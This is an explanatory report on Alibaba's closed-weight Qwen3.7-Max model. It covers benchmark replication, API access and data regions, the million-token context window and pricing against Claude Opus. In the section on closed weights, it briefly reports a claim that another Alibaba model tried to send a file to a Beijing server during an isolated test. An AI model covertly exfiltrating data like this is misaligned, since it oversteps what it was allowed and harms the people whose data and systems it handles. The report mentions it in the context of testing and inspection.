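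If Artificial Analysis did measure about 75%, that would be the best outside support for Alibaba's terminal result, and it would be close to the 74.6 predicted from Alibaba's 69.7 using Buchanan and colleagues' data. The large gap from Vals AI's figure doesn't rule out such a measurement, because the four rivals' scores are also 5 to 14 points higher in *Motif 3* than in Vals AI's ranking. But the number could equally have come from Alibaba, like others in the same column, and relying on it without knowing who ran the test would be unwise.

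### Has anyone repeated the headline results?

No outside organisation is known to have repeated either result.

There is no sign that any outside evaluator has tried to test Qwen3.7-Max on SWE-Bench Pro. FlowHunt uses independent scores for its rankings where it has them, and it still lists the model's 60.6% as self-reported and unranked. Nobody can repeat Alibaba's test exactly for now because Alibaba has published neither its refined tasks nor its harness. An outside group could still run the model on the original 731 tasks, as CAIS did for other models, using the same set-up for each. That would show whether Qwen3.7-Max beats Claude Opus 4.6 on this kind of work, even if the score weren't comparable with Alibaba's 60.6%.

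Vals AI ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under different conditions from Alibaba's and got a much lower score. Because the conditions differed, the lower score doesn't show that Alibaba misreported anything. A proper check would use the time and hardware limits that Alibaba disclosed. The tasks and harness are public, so any group with a modest budget could run this check while Alibaba keeps the May snapshot online.

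Outsiders haven't checked the 35-hour chip demonstration either. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* pointed out soon after the launch that the demonstration was an internal test that no independent benchmark had validated. Repeating the test would require access to Alibaba's chip.

### Chosen settings and shared settings

A developer's own test shows what a model can do under settings that suit it. Alibaba knows how Qwen3.7-Max was trained to call tools, how long it tends to reason and which temperature works best. But Alibaba also has an incentive to stop adjusting the settings once the score looks good, and developers rarely tune settings as carefully for rival models.

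Vals AI tests all models in the same harness for fairness, though it accepts that a different harness might suit a particular model better. Each score therefore partly reflects how well the model suits the shared harness. Programmers who use a harness with good editing tools may get better results from Qwen3.7-Max than they would expect from its score of 68.8%.

Results from shared settings are the better guide for choosing between models, provided that more than one evaluator gets a similar result. The terminal tests roughly meet that condition, since Vals AI and Artificial Analysis both place Qwen3.7-Max among the ten best models at the time, behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. For repository work, there is only one outside run and its result is odd, so a buyer would do better to try the model on some of their own bugs than to trust either 68.8% or 80.4%.

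If the model failed those 40 or so tasks because of mini-SWE-agent, Alibaba's training across many harnesses worked less well than its launch post suggests.

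## API-only access and the million-token context window

Alibaba sells Qwen3.7-Max only as a service and keeps the weights, so buyers who want to try it on their own bugs have to send their code to someone else's servers. Alibaba controls where the code goes, which version of the model runs and how long it stays available. Buyers also have to take the million-token context window largely on trust. Alibaba documents it clearly, but none of the tests with a disclosed window size used more than about a quarter of it.

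### Connecting through Model Studio

The main way to access Qwen3.7-Max is through Model Studio, which Alibaba calls Bailian in China. In August, Alibaba Cloud listed it in five regions: Beijing, Singapore, Frankfurt, Virginia and Tokyo. A customer picks a region, creates a key (a secret code that identifies the account) and sends requests to that region's web address. Keys don't work across regions, and Alibaba Cloud's *Base URL overview* warns that a key from the wrong billing plan also produces an error.

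The region a customer chooses determines where Alibaba stores their data, but not necessarily where the model runs. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Regions and service deployment scopes*, Alibaba processes each request within a "deployment scope" and returns the result to the chosen region. Alibaba Cloud's *Model list* (April 2026) says international requests to Singapore can run anywhere outside mainland China, while requests with the "global" scope can run anywhere.

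The ordinary Qwen3.7-Max has the global scope in Virginia, so a company that picks Virginia could apparently still have its code processed in China. Alibaba Cloud sells a separate version, "qwen3.7-max-us", with a US-only scope.

Model Studio accepts requests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's API formats, so customers can keep using software they wrote for either one. Alibaba Cloud gives the example of Claude Code, which normally sends its requests to Anthropic. The customer replaces Anthropic's address with Alibaba's, supplies an Alibaba key and enters "qwen3.7-max" as the model name. Claude Code still reads files and runs commands on the customer's computer, but it now acts on Qwen3.7-Max's output.

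Claude Code also has a setting for a second, faster model that handles small jobs. Alibaba's example sets this to Qwen3.7-Max too, presumably because a request for a Claude model would fail on Alibaba's servers.

The API format can affect which features work. Alibaba Cloud lists the model's built-in web search, web-page reader and code interpreter under Responses, the newer of OpenAI's two formats. But Qianwen's *Thinking*, an Alibaba guide from shortly before Qwen3.7, says customers can cap the length of a model's reasoning only in the older Chat Completions format or Alibaba's own format. Customers may therefore have had to choose between the built-in tools and a reasoning cap.

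### Other places to use it

Qwen3.7-Max was available through the Model Studio API and, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, free to account holders on Alibaba's chat site. Several companies also resold access, including OpenRouter, the web-hosting company Vercel (through its AI Gateway), and the smaller services EmpirioLabs and WaveSpeedAI. The Decoder's launch report that the model was available only through the Model Studio API was therefore a little too narrow.

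"API-only" describes how customers reach the model, even if a reseller bills them. Resellers can't download the weights, so they almost certainly forward requests to Alibaba. EmpirioLabs lists the region as Singapore and answers "No" under "native inference", which is consistent with forwarding. A reseller can put many companies' models on one bill, but the customer's code still ends up on Alibaba's servers, and the reseller can't keep the model running after Alibaba withdraws it.

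### Is Qwen3.7-Max still on sale?

In early December 2026, existing customers can almost certainly still use Qwen3.7-Max. Alibaba may have closed it to new ones.

In August, Alibaba Cloud still included Qwen3.7-Max alongside its successor, Qwen3.8-Max, in a subscription for coding tools. Later evidence of its availability is indirect. Under its *Model decommissioning policy*, Alibaba Cloud gives at least three months' notice before it switches off a stable model. New users lose access on the day of the notice, and the company may gradually lower rate limits for existing users. Once the model is switched off, all requests fail.

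Alibaba's most recent round of model retirements was on 10 October, so it had to give notice by 10 July. At that point Qwen3.7-Max was its newest Max model and less than two months old, so announcing its retirement would have been very strange. The next round is on 19 January 2027. If Qwen3.7-Max is in that round, existing customers can use it until then, but new customers would have lost access by 19 October.

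The preview version has much less protection. Alibaba needs to give only 14 days' notice before it withdraws a preview.

### What closed weights prevent

If Alibaba retired the 20 May version, nobody could repeat the May tests, whereas anyone who saves a copy of an open-weight model can run exactly the same model years later. Alibaba Cloud wrote in its April list that it typically keeps a snapshot until one month after releasing the next one. Under that rule, it could have retired the 20 May version on 8 July, but it still listed that version in August.

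Alibaba removes older models. Alibaba Cloud's *Notice on the Decommissioning of Certain Historical Mainline Models* scheduled "qwen-max" for withdrawal in Beijing and Singapore on 13 July 2026. In Singapore, that name referred to Qwen2.5-Max, released in January 2025, so the model was due to be withdrawn there after about a year and a half.

In Beijing, "qwen-max" instead pointed to a snapshot from September 2024, so two researchers could have requested "qwen-max" in the same week and tested different models. Requesting a dated snapshot avoids this problem, but outsiders still can't check whether Alibaba has changed how it runs the snapshot, for example by compressing the weights to save memory.

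Because the weights are closed, users also can't host the model themselves. A bank or defence contractor whose rules forbid sending code outside its own network therefore can't use it at all.

For most other customers, the lack of open weights is a smaller loss than it may seem. Alibaba hasn't disclosed the size of Qwen3.7-Max, but Qwen3-Max had a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model of that size needs a terabyte of memory for its weights alone, which takes thirteen accelerators with 80 GB each. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* points out that few teams could run Alibaba's next and larger model themselves. The practical benefit of open weights is that hosting companies compete on price and privacy, and some keep no customer data.

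The ability to inspect a model's weights is harder to replace. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports a claim by the AI company Cohere that an open Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, tried to send a file to a Beijing server during a test in an isolated environment. A careful tester could catch a closed model doing this too, because the harness runs the model's commands on the tester's own machine. But open weights also let other researchers rerun the test on an identical copy and look inside the model for the cause, whereas with Qwen3.7-Max they can study only its output.

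### Alibaba's changing release policy

Alibaba doesn't say in its launch post why it kept Qwen3.7-Max closed, but the likely reason is money. In *The open-source runway*, a newsletter article from the month before the launch, Jordamøn (2026) connects Alibaba's closed models to its target of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years. Under this strategy, free small models attract developers, and Alibaba earns money when those developers need its best models or rent its servers. This explanation fits Alibaba's promise to keep releasing open models in "developer-friendly sizes" and its decision, reported in *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, to start charging for its coding tool Qwen Code.

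The policy has not moved in one direction, though.

| Model | Release | Weights | Context window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 16 February 2026 | Open | 262,144 tokens, extensible to 1,010,000 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 20 May 2026 | Closed | 1,000,000 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Early August 2026, weights on 12 August | Open, text-only version | 1,000,000 by API, less in the downloadable version |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | Closed | 1,000,000 |

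Competition was probably a major reason for Qwen's first open release of a Max-class model. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes that other Chinese companies had been trading the lead among open models in Alibaba's absence, and that Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max days after Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available.

Alibaba reserves some features for its own service. The downloadable Qwen3.8-Max can't read images or video and doesn't support the full million-token window. Its licence also requires companies that earn over $50 million a year from hosting it, or from coding assistants built on it, to negotiate separate terms.

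Alibaba went back to closed weights with Qwen4-Max, and TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* notes that the company gave no sizes or dates for the smaller open models it has promised. Alibaba seems to decide model by model whether to publish weights, so its release of Qwen3.8-Max's weights is little reason to expect that it will ever publish those of Qwen3.7-Max.

### How much fits in one request

The million-token window was new for the Max tier, but Alibaba already offered one in the cheaper Qwen3.5-Plus. Qwen3-Max had a window of 262,144 tokens. If a line of code averages ten tokens, a million-token window holds about 100,000 lines.

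Alibaba Cloud and its launch-time product page give these limits for Qwen3.7-Max:

| | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Context window | 1,000,000 |
| Longest input, reasoning off | 991,808 |
| Longest input, reasoning on | 983,616 |
| Longest reply at launch | 65,536 |
| Longest reply by August | 131,072 |
| Longest reasoning by August | 262,144 |

Because of the reply limit at launch, customers in May couldn't have copied Alibaba's own Terminal-Bench 2.0 run, which allowed longer replies.

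A single request can't reach all the limits in the table. TecAdmin explains that in Qwen4-Max, which has the same input limits, the reasoning and the reply share the window with the input. Qwen3.7-Max very likely works the same way, since its input limit also falls when reasoning is on. An input of 983,616 tokens would then leave 16,384 for the reasoning and the reply together. To leave room for the longest reasoning and reply, a customer would have to keep the input below about 607,000 tokens.

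This also explains why resellers list different numbers. WaveSpeedAI lists a maximum input of 934,464 tokens, which is the full window minus the 65,536 tokens of a maximum-length reply. EmpirioLabs lists a "context window" of 983,600 tokens, which is the input limit with reasoning on.

Reasoning counts as output while the model is writing it. If the harness sends that reasoning back with a later request, it counts towards the input limit, like the rest of the conversation.

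### How an agent fills the window

Suppose the owner of the shop with the double discount asks the model to move the billing program to a new payment company. The numbers here are invented. The instructions and tool descriptions take 10,000 tokens. The model reads 20 files of 6,000 tokens each, which adds 120,000. It then makes 100 edits and test runs at 1,500 tokens each, including the results, which adds 150,000. Before each of these 120 actions, it writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning, which adds 360,000.

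By the end, the conversation is 640,000 tokens long, and more than half of it is the model's reasoning. Without the reasoning, it would be 280,000 tokens, still more than either context window Alibaba used in its coding tests.

Qianwen's guide tells developers to include the model's reasoning when they return a tool's result, and warns that leaving it out lowers accuracy. Without the reasoning behind a command in its context, a model is more likely to misinterpret the result or repeat an approach it has already rejected.

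With preserve_thinking turned on, Qwen3.7-Max keeps all its earlier reasoning when the shop owner sends a new message. Tencent Cloud, describing the same choice for its own models, compares reasoning to a rough draft, which the model can either discard when the user moves on to a new problem or keep.

Suppose the owner next asks the model to add refunds, and this job is half the size of the first and adds 315,000 tokens. The conversation ends at 595,000 tokens if the harness drops the reasoning from the first job, or at 955,000, just below the limit, if preserve_thinking is on. With it on, the reasoning behind the payment code's structure stays in context, but any sizeable third request would force the harness to cut or summarise part of the conversation.

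Alibaba's sample code for Qwen3.7-Max includes the option but leaves it off, so customers had to decide on this trade-off themselves. Alibaba later made retention the default in Qwen3.8-Max. According to TecAdmin, Qwen4-Max returns an encrypted block with its reasoning that customers must send back unchanged.

Some real tool results are much larger than the ones in this example. In one launch test of web browser control, Alibaba cut off each browser result at 32,000 tokens. Thirty results of that length would nearly fill the million-token window, and eight would fill the smaller window Alibaba used for Terminal-Bench.

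Qwen3.7-Max made 1,158 tool calls in the 35-hour chip demonstration. To fit in a single million-token window, those calls could have averaged only about 850 tokens each, including the reasoning, the command and the result. That is possible if most steps were small edits and short timing reports. But the model also tested its code 432 times, and if each test had followed a complete 3,000-token rewrite, the rewrites alone would have totaled about 1.3 million tokens, more than the window holds.

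Alibaba says the model kept a coherent strategy "without losing context", but doesn't say whether the harness trimmed or summarised the conversation. The harness probably did. Another long test, a simulated year of running a startup, must have used more than one context window, because Alibaba praises the model for adapting its strategy "across context windows".

Rate limits also make it harder to use the whole window. In August, Alibaba allowed customers in Singapore a million tokens a minute, compared with 5 million in Beijing and 10 million in Virginia. An agent resends the conversation with every command, so one with a nearly full window could take only about one step a minute in Singapore, unless Alibaba exempts cached text from the limit. Most agents would do better with a shorter conversation, which would also cost less.

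### Tests of long inputs

Qwen3.7-Max accepts up to a million tokens, but the published evidence doesn't show how well it uses text anywhere near that length. The two headline coding tests allowed 200,000 and 256,000 tokens, and many of the attempts probably used much less.

Alibaba also ran MRCR-v2, a long-input test, using a protocol from Google DeepMind. The model reads a long artificial conversation in which a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing, and several of the requests are nearly identical. There might be eight poems about lighthouses scattered among hundreds of other pieces. At the end, the user asks for the third lighthouse poem, so the model must keep track of the order of the poems as well as find them. The score depends on how closely the model's answer matches the requested poem.

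Alibaba Cloud used a demanding version of the test, with eight similar pieces of text, which testers call "needles", but only the subset with inputs up to 128,000 tokens, about an eighth of the advertised window. The written part of the launch post includes scores on more than twenty other benchmarks but not the score on this one.

The other result comes from Artificial Analysis's long-context test, which has 100 questions, each about a set of real documents such as company reports or legal texts. The sets average roughly 100,000 tokens, and the answer usually depends on combining facts from several places. Qwen3.7-Max scored 69.0%, according to LLMBase, which republishes Artificial Analysis's figures. With 100 questions, the standard error is about 4.6 points, so the model's true score could easily be in the mid-60s or the mid-70s.

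This is a respectable result on a hard test, and it is more useful than a retrieval score to anyone who wants a model to reason about a large codebase. But the test covers only a tenth of the context window, and neither Alibaba's launch post nor LLMBase's list includes a test near a million tokens.

### Why a 128,000-token score doesn't carry over

Models can do far worse with a million tokens of input than with 128,000. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.0% on the eight-needle version of MRCR-v2 with inputs up to 128,000 tokens and 26.3% at a million, though both lengths fit in the model's context window.

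The drop also varies a lot between models. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported a score of 76% on the eight-needle test at a million tokens, compared with 18.5% for its earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic was the main rival in Alibaba's launch chart, and it published these scores three months before Qwen3.7-Max came out. Alibaba could have run the same test, but either didn't or chose not to feature the result.

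*NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) suggests that retrieval tests understate the problem. It tested models on hidden facts that shared almost no words with the question. For example, a text might mention that a character lives beside the Semper Opera House, and the question would ask who has been to Dresden. The model can't rely on matching words and has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. Of 13 models that claimed windows of at least 128,000 tokens, 11 fell below half of their short-text scores at 32,000 tokens.

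Long inputs seem to make models less accurate even when the models can find the right passage. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports results on mathematics, question-answering and coding tasks. Accuracy fell by between 13.9% and 85% as inputs grew, even when the models could repeat the relevant information perfectly. It also fell when blank space replaced the irrelevant text. That would be a problem for an agent that carries hundreds of thousands of tokens of old test output.

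*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) found performance declines in 18 models, including on tasks as simple as copying a long string of repeated words. All these models are older than Qwen3.7-Max, and the jump from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6 shows that developers can improve long-context performance quickly. The percentages therefore don't transfer to Qwen3.7-Max. But they are a good reason not to assume that a model that does well at 128,000 tokens will also do well at a million.

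Qwen lists its open Qwen3.5 flagship as handling 262,144 tokens natively and about a million with an extension. Developers usually extend a window by changing how the model encodes each token's position, and the extended range tends to be less reliable than the native one. Alibaba hasn't said whether Qwen3.7-Max works this way. If it does, the MRCR-v2 subset, the Artificial Analysis questions and both coding tests would all fit inside the native range, so none of them would have tested the other three quarters of the window.

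## The price, and whether it was one-sixth of Claude Opus 4.7's

At list prices, Qwen3.7-Max cost half as much as Claude Opus 4.7 for input and three-tenths as much for output. A customer whose tokens were 70% input and 30% output would have paid about 36% of Anthropic's price. Alibaba's temporary half-price offer cut that to about 18%, close to one-sixth. But most of what a coding agent sends is repeated text, which both companies bill at a discount, and Qwen's price advantage on that text was smaller or zero.

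### List prices

Alibaba gave no price at the Hangzhou summit. Digital Applied reports that Alibaba published one soon afterwards, and on 25 May described it as roughly half of Opus 4.7's.

| Per million tokens | Qwen3.7-Max, international | Qwen3.7-Max, mainland China | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $2.50 | ¥12 | $5.00 |
| Output | $7.50 | ¥36 | $25.00 |
| Storing text in an explicit cache | $3.125 | ¥15 | $6.25 |
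| Reusing text from an explicit cache | $0.25 | ¥1.20 | $0.50 |
| Reusing text from an implicit cache | $0.50 | ¥2.40 | |

The dollar rates for Qwen come from ModelSmarter, which copied them from Alibaba's console on 8 June. Alibaba Cloud's own page for the model lists prices only in yuan. Its Singapore prices, ¥18.736 for input and ¥56.207 for output, and its three cache rates all match the dollar figures at about 7.49 yuan to the dollar. Anthropic confirms the $5 and $25 for Opus 4.7 in its launch post. The price-comparison site CloudPrice lists the Claude cache rates, with $6.25 for five minutes of storage and $10 for an hour.

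With an explicit cache, the customer's software marks the text to store. The customer pays 25% more than the input price to store it, then 10% of the input price each time it is reused. An implicit cache works automatically and Alibaba charges nothing extra to store the text, but reusing it costs 20% of the input price. This is why sources disagree about Qwen's cached price. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* gives the explicit rate of $0.25, while some resellers list the implicit rate of $0.50.

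Cache discounts also depend on which version a customer requests. Alibaba Cloud lists both kinds of cache for "qwen3.7-max", only the explicit kind for the 20 May snapshot, and neither for the 17 May snapshot. A researcher who pins the 20 May version to keep results repeatable therefore has to set up explicit caching to get any discount on repeated text.

Neither company charged more per token for long inputs. Alibaba applied one rate up to a million tokens, although it triples the input price of the cheaper Qwen3.7-Plus above 256,000 tokens. Qwen3.7-Max wasn't especially cheap compared with similar models, so much of its price gap with Opus 4.7 comes from Opus being expensive. Artificial Analysis puts the median price of comparable models at $2.00 for input, which is less than Qwen's, and $10.00 for output, which is more.

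At Alibaba's own conversion rate, the mainland price of ¥12 and ¥36 is about $1.60 and $4.80, or 36% below the Singapore price. By August, Alibaba charged the same price in Virginia, Frankfurt and Tokyo for requests with the "global" scope. An American company that accepted that its requests might be processed in China paid about 23% of Opus 4.7's price for a 70/30 mix of input and output. If the company wanted its code to stay in the United States, it paid the Singapore price, which was 56% higher.

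### The half-price offer

Alibaba offered Qwen3.7-Max at $1.25 for input and $3.75 for output within days of the launch. traeai's *Paul Couvert on X* reposts a 24 May message about the 50% discount on Alibaba Cloud. On 25 May, the reseller LLM Gateway showed the reduced prices, attributed the discount to Alibaba, and displayed a countdown with 27 days left, so the offer was due to end at about 22 June. The offer also halved the implicit cache rate to $0.25.

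Qoder, Alibaba's coding tool, ran a separate promotion that ended at the same time. Qoder's *Qwen3.7-Max at Half Price* (2026) gives the dates as 26 May to 22 June. Paid subscribers got the model at half price inside Qoder's products, and new users on a trial plan got 100 free calls a day. The promotion did not change the API price.

The API offer seems to have continued after its countdown ended. Tabbit, which makes an AI browser, recorded that Alibaba's international price page still showed "limited-time 50% off" on 18 August. Alibaba may have extended the offer or started a second one. By September, Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* no longer showed the label for Qwen3.7-Max. Although that document is meant to list only standard prices, it did show a 20% discount on Qwen3.7-Plus, so the half-price offer on Qwen3.7-Max had probably ended.

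### Where one-sixth comes from

Build Fast with AI, one of the sites that make the one-sixth claim, lists Opus 4.7 at $15 for input and $75 for output. Qwen's $2.50 input price is exactly one-sixth of $15, so the wrong Claude price is enough to explain the claim.

The same mistake appears in Claude API Cookbook's *Claude Opus 4.7 Pricing*. Anthropic charged $15 and $75 for Opus 4.1 in 2025, and both sites may have carried that price forward. It had been out of date for two generations, because Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 all cost $5 and $25, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.7* (2026). Build Fast with AI's prices look unreliable in general, because the site also lists GPT-5.5 at $10 for input, twice the figure in Digital Applied's table.

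Correct prices can also produce the one-sixth figure. During the half-price offer, Qwen's input and output prices added up to $5, exactly one-sixth of Opus 4.7's $30. Adding the two prices is a crude comparison because it assumes that a customer sends and receives equal amounts of text.

| Comparison | Qwen3.7-Max | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price, input | $2.50 | $5.00 | 50% |
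| List price, output | $7.50 | $25.00 | 30% |
| List price, 70% input and 30% output | $4.00 | $11.00 | 36% |
| Half-price offer, 70% input and 30% output | $2.00 | $11.00 | 18% |
| Half-price offer, equal input and output | $2.50 | $15.00 | 17% |
| List price, input, with the wrong Opus price | $2.50 | $15.00 | 17% |

One-sixth was about right in late May if the writer specified that it was the offer price. It is wrong by a factor of about two for the model's normal price. Using the wrong Opus price doesn't consistently give one-sixth either, because Qwen's output would then cost one-tenth as much as Claude's.

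### An agent run of 100 calls

Agentic coding differs from all of these mixes because the harness resends the whole conversation with every call. In a hypothetical example, an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and makes 100 calls. On each call the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and commands, and the tools return another 1,000. The conversation grows by 2,000 tokens a call, so the last request is 208,000 tokens long.

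Over the whole run, the harness sends 10.9 million tokens, of which only 208,000 are new. The model writes 100,000. Without any caching, Qwen3.7-Max would cost $28 and Opus 4.7 would cost $57. With caching, both bills fall steeply:

| | Tokens | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen, explicit cache | Qwen, implicit cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 208,000 | $1.30 | $0.65 | $0.52 |
| Reused input | 10,692,000 | $5.35 | $2.67 | $5.35 |
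| Output | 100,000 | $2.50 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| Total | | $9.15 | $4.07 | $6.62 |
| Share of Opus's cost | | 100% | 45% | 72% |

Reused text makes up more than half of each bill, even at a discount of 80% or 90%. Alibaba charges $0.50 for it under automatic (implicit) caching, the same as Anthropic, so a customer who relied on that cache saved nothing on the largest part of the bill. The low output price reduces the bill less than you would expect from the price list, because output is less than 1% of the tokens in the run.

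The half-price offer would have cut the bill with the implicit cache to $3.31, or 36% of Opus's. If the offer also covered the explicit cache, the bill with that cache would have been $2.04, or 22% of Opus's. Even this most favourable combination was above one-sixth, or about 17%.

These figures assume the cache always works. If a harness edits an early part of the conversation, the stored copy is useless from the edit onward. Anthropic's cheaper storage can expire while a test suite runs for more than five minutes, and the customer then has to pay to store everything again. An implicit cache doesn't guarantee a hit either. Alibaba also sells batch processing at half price in Beijing, but customers can't combine it with the cache discount, and batch processing is of little use to an agent because each request depends on the previous result.

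Longer runs weaken the cost argument for Qwen3.7-Max for customers on the implicit cache. Build Fast with AI argues instead that the difference in cost makes it the obvious choice for runs with hundreds of tool calls, like Alibaba's 35-hour demonstration. But reused text grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, while new text and output grow only in proportion. With 200 calls instead of 100, reused text rises from 10.7 million tokens to 41.4 million. Qwen would then cost $23.22 with the implicit cache, or 82% of Opus's $28.25. With the explicit cache it would cost $13.12, or 46%, so anyone planning such runs had good reason to set up the explicit cache.

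A simpler blended price from Artificial Analysis supports the same conclusion. It assumes that 70% of tokens are reused input, 20% are new input and 10% are output. On that mix, Artificial Analysis puts Qwen3.7-Max at $1.60 per million tokens. Its Portuguese-language page, *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Claude Opus 4.7*, puts the Claude model at $3.85. Qwen's blended price is therefore 42% of Claude's. Both figures imply a price of $0.50 per million tokens of reused input.

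### If Qwen writes more

Opus 4.7's output price was 3.3 times Qwen3.7-Max's ($25 divided by $7.50). If Qwen wrote 3.3 times as many tokens for the same job, the two output bills would be equal.

In an agent run, the extra text would cost more than that if the harness keeps it, because later calls would include it as input. If Qwen wrote 3,333 tokens per call in the example above while Opus still wrote 1,000, Qwen's output would cost $2.50, the same as Opus's. But the conversation would also grow about twice as fast, and the full run would cost $9.37 with the explicit cache, slightly more than Opus's $9.15. With the implicit cache it would cost $14.60. Qwen would lose its price advantage if it wrote 3.2 times as much as Opus with the explicit cache, or 1.7 times as much with the implicit one.

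Digital Applied raised a version of this objection in May. Qwen3.7-Max wrote 97 million tokens in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index tests, and Digital Applied compares this with a median of about 24 million. Digital Applied calculates that a workload costing $180 at the median length would cost about $727 with Qwen, and concludes that the saving over Opus 4.7 is smaller than the list prices imply.

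The arithmetic is right, but Opus 4.7's token use is far from that median. It generated 102 million tokens when Artificial Analysis ran the same index in April, slightly more than Qwen. At list prices, the output cost $2,550 for Opus and about $728 for Qwen, or 29% as much. In Vals AI's coding runs, Qwen3.7-Max also used about as many tokens per task as Claude Opus 4.6.

Artificial Analysis ran Opus 4.7 at its highest reasoning setting. Anthropic recommends the second or third highest for coding, and the model produces fewer output tokens at those settings. But to match Qwen's output cost, Opus would have to finish the same tests in about 29 million tokens, less than a third of what it used. Using fewer tokens would probably also lower its score.

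### What the test runs cost

Artificial Analysis spent about $4,406 on its April run of Opus 4.7, with no discount for cached input. It doesn't appear to have released a matching total for Qwen3.7-Max, but its other figures allow an estimate. Opus's output cost $2,550, which leaves $1,856 for input, or about 371 million tokens. If Qwen used the same number of input tokens, its input cost $928 and its whole run about $1,656, or 38% of the cost of Opus's. This is close to the 36% for a 70/30 mix. The assumption of equal input is the estimate's main weakness, because the index includes agentic tests, in which a model that takes more steps also takes in more tokens.

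A lower total for Qwen3.7-Max isn't directly comparable with Opus 4.7's $4,406. Tabbit records that in August, Artificial Analysis listed a cost of $1,063.86 for Qwen3.7-Max, or $0.54 per task, with 100 million tokens of output. (Tabbit marks these figures as unverified because it couldn't recheck the original page.) The Qwen total is 24% of the Opus total, but by then the index contained different tests, and Artificial Analysis (2026) had announced in June that it was starting to count cached input. Both changes could affect the total.

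The same August data allow a fairer comparison with Claude Opus 5, which had the same list price as Opus 4.7. At its highest setting, Opus 5 cost $2.34 per task, so Qwen3.7-Max cost 23% as much. Opus 5 scored considerably higher on the index, with 63 points to Qwen's 47. Cheaper models had also overtaken Qwen by then. DeepSeek's updated V4 Pro scored 53 at $0.25 per task, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 56 at $0.40.

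Customers pay for failed attempts as well as finished work. If the 100-call run above succeeds as often as each model did on Vals AI's Terminal-Bench 2.0 test (59.2% of the time for Qwen and 68.5% for Opus 4.7), each success costs $6.88 with Qwen and $13.35 with Opus, using the explicit cache. Qwen's cost therefore rises from 45% to 52% of Opus's. Qwen still saves about $6.50 per finished job, but a programmer who earns $60 an hour is paid that much in under seven minutes, and working out why an agent's change broke refunds can easily take longer.

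### Do the two models count tokens alike?

The price of processing a piece of text depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens in the text. Each model has a tokenizer that splits text into tokens, and different tokenizers can split the same file into quite different numbers of tokens.

Anthropic changed its tokenizer with Opus 4.7 and says the same input can take 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as in Opus 4.6, depending on the type of content. The list price stayed the same, so some customers paid up to 35% more to send the same text.

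How Qwen's tokenizer compares with either version is unclear, and Anthropic's figures don't cover it. If Qwen counted text the way Opus 4.6 did, Opus 4.7's effective price would be as much as 35% higher than its list price suggests, and Qwen's price for the 70/30 mix would fall from 36% of Opus 4.7's to as little as 27%. If Qwen's tokenizer produced more tokens than Opus 4.7's, that percentage would rise above 36%. Anyone with access to both APIs could check by sending them the same source files and comparing the number of input tokens billed.

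This uncertainty affects the 100-call example, which assumes equal token counts, but not the comparison of output costs in Artificial Analysis's tests, because the 97 million and 102 million are the tokens each company would bill.

### Prices since May

Alibaba has cut the price of each new Max model sold outside China, but it has not changed the list price of Qwen3.7-Max. Alibaba Cloud still listed the model at ¥12 and ¥36 in late November, after Qwen4-Max launched.

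| | Input | Output | Mainland China | Extra cost of the international version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | $2.50 | $7.50 | ¥12 and ¥36 | 56% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | $2.00 | $6.00 | ¥12 and ¥36 | 25% |
| Qwen4-Max | $1.50 | $4.50 | ¥10 and ¥30 | 9% |

Most of the reduction came from a smaller surcharge for customers outside China. The international price fell by 40% over the three models, while the mainland price fell by a sixth. Alibaba now charges very little extra to customers who want to keep their code out of China.

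A lower price per token didn't always mean a lower bill. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Qwen3.8-Max had a list price a fifth lower than Qwen3.7-Max's but used so many tokens that it cost $1.13 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, about twice the $0.54 that Tabbit recorded for Qwen3.7-Max in August. Qwen3.8-Max also scored much higher. Costs per task also change with the tests, and by October, with harder tests in its index, Artificial Analysis put Qwen3.7-Max at $0.93.

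Anthropic also cut its prices with Claude Opus 5.5, which costs $4 for input and $20 for output, a fifth less than Opus 5. Anthropic estimates that typical workloads cost 40% less to run. For coding agents, the bigger change is in the price of reused text, which fell from $0.50 to $0.20. The cost-management company CloudZero reports that Opus 5 and the older Opus 4 models still cost $5 for input and $25 for output.

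Reused text costs $0.20 on Opus 5.5, less than on Qwen3.7-Max with either cache. If Anthropic still adds 25% to the input price for storing text, the 100-call run costs $5.18 on Opus 5.5. The same run on Qwen3.7-Max costs $4.07 with the explicit cache, which is now only about a fifth less than on the far stronger Opus 5.5, and $6.62 with the implicit cache, which is more.

Alibaba's most favorable price comparison today is between Qwen4-Max and Opus 5.5. Qwen4-Max's list price is 37.5% of Opus 5.5's for input and 22.5% for output. If Alibaba's usual explicit cache rates apply to Qwen4-Max, the same run costs $2.44, or 47% of its cost on Opus 5.5. The share was almost the same in May for Qwen3.7-Max against Opus 4.7.
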